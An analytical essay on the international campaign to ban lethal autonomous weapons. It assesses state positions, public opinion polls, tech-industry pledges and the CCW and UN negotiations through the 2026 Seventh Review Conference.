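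To be listed as supporting a ban, a government had to call for one in its own name. The Non-Aligned Movement, with about 125 members, repeatedly called for a binding instrument, but Wareham did not count its members on that basis and invited them to make national statements. Promises not to acquire the weapons weren't enough either. The head of Germany's cyber command told the Munich Security Conference in 2018 that Germany had no intention of procuring them, and some people took this as support for a ban. Wareham replied in *Want To Worry About AI?* (2018) that this was not the same as working toward a treaty. Canada's prime minister instructed his foreign minister to advance efforts to ban the weapons, but Canada stayed off the list because its officials had not supported negotiating a treaty. Bolivia was listed because of its only statement, made in April 2015.

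China was the hardest state to classify. On 13 April 2018 its delegation said it wanted a CCW protocol prohibiting the use of fully autonomous weapons. When the campaign asked for details, the delegation replied that China did not want to ban the development or production of these weapons. Wareham called this a partial ban and put an asterisk beside China's name, which she had not done for any state before. A ban on use alone would let a country build and stockpile the weapons, then use them as soon as it decided to break the ban.

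Wareham had a diplomatic reason for including China anyway. China considered existing law insufficient, which meant that the five permanent members of the UN Security Council no longer agreed with one another. But she told Collective 20 that she wondered how sincere China was, and she recorded in 2020 that it had not explicitly repeated its call. Including China also made the list look stronger than it was, because the other five countries she named as investing heavily in autonomous weapons (Israel, Russia, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States) were all absent from it.

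The list of states asking for a ban had also nearly stopped growing. It grew from 19 at the end of 2016 to 28 at the end of 2018, but only Jordan and Namibia joined in the next 20 months.

### The polls

The market research company Ipsos surveyed opinion on autonomous weapons three times, and the campaign commissioned the second and third surveys. According to Amnesty International USA, the first survey, in January 2017, covered 23 countries and found 56 percent of respondents opposed to the use of lethal autonomous weapons, 24 percent not opposed and 19 percent unsure. In late 2018 Ipsos questioned 18,795 adults in 26 countries. Ipsos (2019) reported that opposition had risen to 61 percent, with 22 percent in favor and 17 percent unsure. The third survey, which began in November 2020, covered 20,505 adults in 28 countries and found 61 percent opposed and 21 percent in favor.

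Ipsos used the same wording in each survey, as given in *Global Survey Highlights Continued Opposition to Fully Autonomous Weapons* (2021). It told respondents that the United Nations was reviewing the strategic, legal and moral implications of autonomous weapons, which, unlike current drones, could select and attack targets "without human intervention". It then asked how people felt about "the use of such lethal autonomous weapons systems in war".

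The answers are good evidence that most people dislike the idea when they hear it described. In 2020 opponents outnumbered supporters in every country except India, where 56 percent were in favor. But in ten of the 28 countries, including China, India and Russia, respondents were more urban, educated or affluent than the population as a whole. The rise after 2017 may also be partly due to the change in the countries surveyed.

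The polls are weak evidence of support for a treaty because Ipsos never asked about one. It also did not ask whether people would change their minds if an enemy had the weapons, or if the weapons killed fewer civilians than human soldiers do. Those cases matter most to defenders of the technology. The reference to a UN review of moral implications may have made some respondents wary.

Human Rights Watch (2019) then announced that the second survey showed opposition to the "development" of the weapons, but Ipsos had asked only about their use. The distinction between development and use was also the reason for China's asterisk. The campaign had a better question in October 2019, when YouGov asked people in ten European countries whether their country "should work towards an international ban" (Human Rights Watch, 2019).

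Respondents who opposed the weapons could choose their reasons from a list. In 2018, 66 percent of them said that machines should not be allowed to kill, and only 21 percent said that the weapons would be illegal. The public evidently responds better to the moral argument than to the legal one that Human Rights Watch starts from.

In Human Rights Watch (2021), Wareham said that public concerns were "telling political leaders to act now". There was little sign that leaders felt much pressure. In 2018, the strongest public opposition to killer robots was recorded in Turkey, at 78 percent, and South Korea, at 74 percent. Yet Wareham listed both governments as opposing new law, and South Korea had helped block negotiations that August.

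### Google, the researchers' pledge and other fears about AI

Technology companies responded faster than governments. Google was working on Project Maven, a Pentagon program that used AI to analyze drone footage. In March 2018 the campaign wrote to the company about its role and invited it to endorse a ban. Thousands of tech workers demanded that Google never build "warfare technology". In June it agreed to leave the project and published principles in which it promised not to "design or deploy" AI for use in weapons. The campaign reported that Wareham had been consulting with the company, but the employees probably had more influence, because Google could not easily replace them.

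In April 2018, AI researchers called for a boycott of KAIST, a South Korean university that had opened a military AI center with the arms manufacturer Hanwha. The university's president said it had no intention of developing lethal autonomous weapons, and the researchers called off the boycott within days.

In July the Future of Life Institute published a pledge against lethal autonomous weapons. Signatories promised not to develop, make, trade or use them, and not to support anyone else in doing so. More than 200 companies and organizations, including Google DeepMind, and over 2,600 individuals signed it. Wareham thought the pledge sent governments a powerful message because the signatories were not waiting for regulation.

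But the promises were not legally binding, a defect they shared with the voluntary declarations that Wareham criticized when states proposed them. In February 2025 Google removed the commitment on weapons from its principles. Workers also may not know what they are contributing to. Wareham told Collective 20 that governments sometimes present a project as disaster relief or communications when it is for fighting wars.

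Wareham drew on the growing interest in AI but kept her subject apart from more speculative fears. At the Munich conference in 2018 she reluctantly shared a stage with Sophia, a humanoid show robot that was scripted to say it was not a killer robot. She complained afterward that such machines give a false impression of intelligence, and she was wary of hype about an AI arms race. She suggested that people who wanted to worry about AI could concentrate on the imminent and achievable task of regulating autonomy in weapons. She was concerned with "actual things that can kill people physically", not with cyberattacks. By 2020 she was calling autonomous weapons the "sharpest point" of a range of digital problems and saying that the campaign had to acknowledge the others.

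This is a sensible way to present the issue, since people can object to a gun that chooses whom to shoot without a theory about superhuman machines. Wareham did not always keep to it. *Stopping Killer Robots* calls the weapons an "existential threat to humanity", which is hard to reconcile with the border sentry guns and radar-hunting drones that she gave Collective 20 as examples.

### The Sixth Review Conference

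The pandemic disrupted the talks in 2020, and in November states failed to agree on a program of work for 2021. Wareham left the coordinator's job in March 2021, while the talks were stalled. When they resumed, the Belgian chair, Ambassador Pecsteen, drafted a report with two tracks, one for unacceptable systems and one for systems that needed regulation to ensure human control. He also proposed a mandate to "negotiate an instrument" in 2022. Stop Killer Robots' *GGE pushes decisions to critical Review Conference* (2021) describes how a small group, including the United States, the United Kingdom, India and Russia, used the consensus rule to remove all this on the last day.

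That left the decision to the review conference, which opened on 13 December. In *General Statement to the Convention on Conventional Weapons Sixth Review Conference*, Simpson (2021) urged states on behalf of Human Rights Watch not to renew the old mandate and meet for two weeks or less the next year. States did almost exactly that, agreeing to "consider proposals" and elaborate possible measures over ten days in 2022, if funding allowed. A US proposal to spend two years on a voluntary code of conduct got little support. Portugal suggested compiling the existing law that applies to autonomy in weapons, but others thought this would not address an urgent problem.

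Accounts differ on who was to blame. Human Rights Watch (2021) held Russia, the United States, India and Israel primarily responsible, while The Japan Times (2021) named Japan and the United States. Al Arabiya's *UN talks adjourn without deal to regulate killer robots* (2021) cited unnamed sources who followed the talks as saying that Russia, India and the United States were among those doubting the need for a treaty. There was no vote, so objections were not counted, and a government with doubts could let others voice them.

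Human Rights Watch said that these few states had frustrated a majority. It named 40 countries that had called for new law, though China's call was "on use only". The majority also depended on dozens more countries that had endorsed the goal through regional groups and the Non-Aligned Movement. Wareham had not accepted that kind of support for her ban list. The claim was plausible, but some of those governments had never committed themselves individually.

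The Arms Control Association's *Conference Makes No Progress on Robotic Weapons* reported that the experts had made significant progress in 2021 on what a new protocol might contain. Switzerland's disarmament ambassador, Felix Baumann, warned that technology might overtake the talks. Steve Goose of Human Rights Watch concluded that countries needed "a different avenue", and his organization again cited the independent negotiations that had produced the landmine and cluster munition treaties.

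## The General Assembly and the 2026 deadline

In November 2022 Human Rights Watch and Harvard's International Human Rights Clinic published a 40-page report on where else states could negotiate while talks in Geneva stayed blocked. According to Common Dreams, the report said states could work through the UN General Assembly, where the treaty banning nuclear weapons began, or negotiate outside the UN, as they had for landmines and cluster munitions. Docherty argued that delay in the CCW gave developers more time to hone the technology and make it commercially viable. Wareham posted the same day that a treaty was achievable "if negotiated in a new forum".

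The Assembly decides by vote, so no single government can stop it from opening negotiations. It also includes dozens of countries that never joined the CCW. But a treaty negotiated there can't bind states that don't join it. A large majority adopted the nuclear ban treaty in 2017 over the objections of the nuclear powers, and none of those powers has joined. Russia and the United States would probably not join a treaty on autonomous weapons reached the same way, and the treaty would depend heavily on the stigma that Docherty expects a ban to create.

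Some of the support for a treaty was still weak. In October 2022, 70 countries had told the Assembly's disarmament committee that they wanted "internationally agreed rules and limits", a phrase that could also cover a political declaration.

### Building a majority in New York

Governments that wanted a treaty then held a series of regional conferences. Costa Rica hosted the first in February 2023, where more than 30 Latin American and Caribbean states adopted the Belén Communiqué, which called for urgent negotiation of a legally binding instrument. Wareham wrote about the communiqué for Human Rights Watch. Caribbean governments issued their own declaration that September, and West African governments followed in Freetown, Sierra Leone, in April 2024. Through these meetings, governments that had rarely led the discussion in Geneva committed to seeking a treaty, though the meetings themselves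 could not produce one.

In October 2023 the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, and the president of the International Committee of the Red Cross, Mirjana Spoljaric Egger, jointly asked states to conclude a treaty by 2026. Neither can enforce that deadline, but campaigners could now press governments to meet a date set outside the campaign.

The Assembly passed its first resolution on autonomous weapons that December, by 152 votes to 4 with 11 abstentions, and asked Guterres to collect states' views. On 2 December 2024 it voted to hold its own meeting on the subject. Human Rights Watch's *UN: Start Talks on Treaty to Ban ‘Killer Robots’* (2025) reports that 166 states voted in favor, 15 abstained, and only Belarus, North Korea and Russia voted against. But a vote for a meeting commits a government to very little. The same release puts the number of countries that supported negotiating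 a treaty at more than 120, well short of 166.

Officials from 96 countries came to New York for the meeting on 12 and 13 May 2025, at least two dozen of them from states outside the CCW. Sierra Leone's foreign minister, Musa Timothy Kabba, said that every UN member should help shape the rules, regardless of its size or technological capability. Algeria, El Salvador and Ireland raised the right to life, and Austria, Costa Rica and Guatemala were among those worried about accountability. Human Rights Watch had preferred the Assembly partly because it could consider this wider range of concerns, while the CCW had kept to military, legal and technological questions under international humanitarian law. Most of the states that called for a treaty wanted a strict prohibition on unpredictable weapons.

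Besides delivering the statements on ethics and humanitarian law, Wareham pressed states to commit to opening treaty negotiations that year. She said dozens of them had expressed "grave concerns and alarm" and now had to do more than state their concerns. She also said autonomous weapons "will invariably violate" humanitarian and human rights law. Her evidence does not support a claim that strong, and her own statement on humanitarian law had been more cautious.

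The year ended without negotiations. The meeting had shown that a forum without a veto could attract wide participation, but the states that could have used the Assembly to start negotiating a treaty preferred to give the CCW one more chance.

### Autonomy in current wars

By November 2026, campaigners were describing killer robots as already in use. An Amnesty International program director called them "no longer a hypothetical future threat", Common Dreams reported in *Rights Groups Call for UN Member States to Back Treaty* (2026).

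There is less public evidence than such statements suggest. In September Human Rights Watch referred to "growing reports" of autonomous weapons on the battlefield but did not describe a particular attack. Manufacturers in Ukraine, Russia and Israel sell weapons that can find and attack targets with AI, but that doesn't establish how soldiers use them. Many drones and loitering munitions, which circle an area before diving on a target, can work with or without an operator choosing the target, and the wreckage will usually look the same either way. The best evidence would be the weapon's settings and logs, but the army that fired it has little reason to publish them.

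Reports about AI in war often concern software that proposes targets, which is not an autonomous weapon as long as a person decides on each attack. The Washington Post reported that US forces used Anthropic's chatbot to identify nearly 1,000 targets in the first day of the war with Iran, and that Israel used AI extensively in Gaza, according to the Ukrainian news site InternetUA (2026). Campaigners have good reason to worry about such software, because it can weaken human control if the person has only seconds to approve a suggestion. But its use is poor evidence that machines are already attacking on their own.

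A demand for a preemptive ban is hard to sustain once armies have the weapons. The landmine treaty becomes a closer precedent than the blinding laser protocol, because states would have to give up equipment that some of them rely on in a war. But governments can no longer plausibly call a treaty premature, as Russia and the United States did in 2019. Campaigners may also be able to point to victims, which they could not do in 2013, although proving that a machine chose those victims would be difficult without the attacker's data.

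### The draft text in Geneva

Meanwhile, the CCW's members had told the expert group in 2023 to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". From 2024 the group's Dutch chair, Ambassador Robert in den Bosch, circulated successive versions of a draft that delegates called the rolling text. It combined prohibitions with regulations, much like the treaty the campaign had proposed.

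Support for negotiating on this basis grew quickly. *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026), by the campaign's monitoring team, Automated Decision Research, counts 46 states in favor at the end of 2025 and 76 by 4 September 2026. Seventy of the 76 belonged to the CCW, a majority of its 128 members. The count uses a looser standard than Wareham's old list because it includes countries that spoke only through a group, such as the African members of the convention.

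Guterres and Spoljaric renewed their appeal in August, writing that the world was "dangerously close to crossing a moral red line" (quoted in Kampmark, 2026, *Autonomous Weapons and Killer Robots*). They asked states to prohibit unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that target people, and called the expert group's work an ideal basis for negotiations.

Wareham had by then left Human Rights Watch, and Docherty spoke for the organization when the group's final session opened. Her statement of 1 September, *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts* (Human Rights Watch, 2026), listed what the draft required for human control and judgment. A responsible chain of command had to be able to assess whether an attack was lawful and ethically acceptable. The draft also required limits on the type of target and on the time, area, scale and number of attacks. Only a person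 could change the targets or the mission, and there had to be a way to deactivate the weapon. Other provisions required the weapons to be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable. Wareham had long asked for several of these conditions.

The draft did not prohibit weapons that target people, but Docherty was willing to leave that to the negotiations. She asked states to adopt the text as it stood or strengthen it, and warned that anything less would undo 12 years of progress.

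### What the experts removed

The chair later told a preparatory committee that the group had adopted its report by consensus on 4 September (United Nations, 2026), but delegates actually finished in the early hours of 5 September. They kept a characterization of autonomous weapons, a statement that compliance with the law requires human control and judgment, and restrictions on systems that cannot comply.

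They removed the references to predictability, reliability, explainability, traceability, ethics, and design and development. They also narrowed the references to international law to international humanitarian law, which leaves out policing and border control.

Losing predictability weakens Wareham's idea of control the most, because an operator who cannot foresee what a weapon will attack has little control over it. One earlier draft had already dropped it, and Human Rights Watch had asked the chair to put it back. Removing the references to design and development also makes the text easier to accept for a state that wants to build the weapons first and decide later how to use them.

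Human Rights Watch blamed "certain states, including Russia and the United States". The Washington Post gave a fuller account, based on documents and three people familiar with the talks. According to Yu's (2026) summary of that account, *US and Russia Led Efforts to Drop 'Human Review Safeguards'*, American and Russian diplomats revised the text intensively over the last 15 hours. The meeting was closed, with the UN's cameras off and civil society out of the room. Tan (2026) reported for the Chinese news agency Xinhua that each of the two countries brought about ten lawyers, nearly twice as many people as other delegations had, and that the smaller delegations could not keep up with the changes.

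According to IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026), the newspaper also reported that the two countries forced the removal of a requirement for people to review targets selected by AI. Human Rights Watch did not list that deletion, so the claim rests on the newspaper's sources, but the two accounts agree on predictability, reliability and ethics.

The American position is surprising because several of the deleted provisions resemble the Pentagon's own 2023 directive. In June, President Trump ordered an update to that directive within 90 days, but the government had not published one by late September.

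The surviving characterization of an autonomous weapon is also less settled than it looks. The experts described a combination of weapons and technological components, "operating together", that can identify, select and engage a target and cause loss of life without intervention by a human operator. Earlier drafts had required the components to be functionally integrated. The legal scholar Aurel Sari argues in EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) that "operating together" is looser. Under the earlier wording, a weather station that supplies data to a missile battery would not have counted as part of the weapon, because the battery can fire without it. In a network where different sensors and programs take turns finding and checking targets, it may now be impossible to know in advance which components belong to the weapon.

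Sari adds that the test is what a system can do, which widens the scope further. States might then have to carry out legal reviews of equipment that is not a weapon. A broad scope suits the campaign because its own proposed treaty is broad. But the reference to loss of life could narrow the text again, because a state might argue that a weapon designed to destroy radars falls outside it. Human Rights Watch had recommended dropping the word "lethal" when describing the subject.

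After the session, the organization said the adopted text was "significantly watered down" but still a sufficient foundation for negotiations. This is difficult to reconcile with Docherty's warning four days earlier. Accepting the text made tactical sense, since rejecting it would have suited the governments that did not want negotiations. But the 76 states had supported earlier versions, between May 2025 and the start of the final session, and campaigners could not assume that all of them also supported the shortened text.

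### From "negotiate" to "elaborate"

The CCW's members met for their Seventh Review Conference on 16 November 2026. Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), published four days earlier, warned that failing to act would leave civilians "dangerously exposed". Russia blocked the agenda on the first day, but most states supported a proposal to negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028, and a dozen wanted to finish within a year. Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states in favor of a binding instrument at the conference's midpoint, according to its *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*.

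Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, followed the wording through the closing days. He is openly in favor of binding rules, and some of what he reports from the closed meetings is second-hand, but the sequence is detailed:

| Time | Wording under discussion | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028 | The majority's starting point |
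| Thursday evening | "Consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate", and "instrument or instruments" as an alternative to "protocol" | Both the task and its result were in dispute |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol" that would mainly specify and codify existing law | New rules would come only "where appropriate" |
| Friday night | A protocol, then an instrument "with the presumption of a protocol", then one with binding and non-binding elements | The presumption of a treaty disappeared |
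| Saturday, about 2:00 | "Negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" | Legal status left for later |
| Saturday, by 3:30 | "Elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" | No negotiation, prohibitions or restrictions mentioned |

Løvold blames both Russia and the United States for weakening the text during the week. He says the last refusals came from Russia, which reportedly objected to the words "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions". Delegates said in the corridors that the head of the Russian delegation claimed to have no instructions from Moscow to accept any negotiations. The United States also opposed a mandate to negotiate a binding ban, according to a news report excerpted in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026).

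The states that wanted a treaty made large concessions during the night. By two in the morning they had given up the commitment to a binding result, and Russia then rejected the verb as well. In hindsight, they might have done better to stop at the protocol and let the conference fail openly, which would have given them a stronger reason to leave. But many of them had spent three years on the text, and failure would have left the expert group without a mandate.

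Under the decision, experts will keep drafting until 2028 and then recommend whether the result should be legally binding, according to the Japanese outlet Nihon Jiji Shimbun (2026). The Swiss foreign ministry, whose ambassador Julien Thöni chaired the conference, called this "a significant step forward". That description has some merit, because states had agreed only to "consider proposals" in 2021 and to formulate elements of an instrument in 2023, and they have now agreed to write the instrument itself. Nothing in the mandate prevents the instrument from containing prohibitions or becoming a protocol.

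Stop Killer Robots called the outcome disappointing and the lowest common denominator, and its executive director, Nicole van Rooijen, said delay put civilians at risk while armies were already deploying the technology. Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute called it "an empty agreement" that would drag out discussions for years. Elke Schwarz, a political theorist at Queen Mary University of London, said the outcome cast doubt on whether the current negotiating framework was viable.

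The critics have the better case. The experts decide by consensus, so Russia and the United States can each block the contents of the instrument and a recommendation to make it binding. In September they showed how much they could remove from a text that most states supported. The decision also means that the CCW will miss the 2026 deadline set by Guterres and Spoljaric by at least two years. Løvold concluded that states serious about binding rules would have to pursue them elsewhere, as Wareham had urged in 2022.
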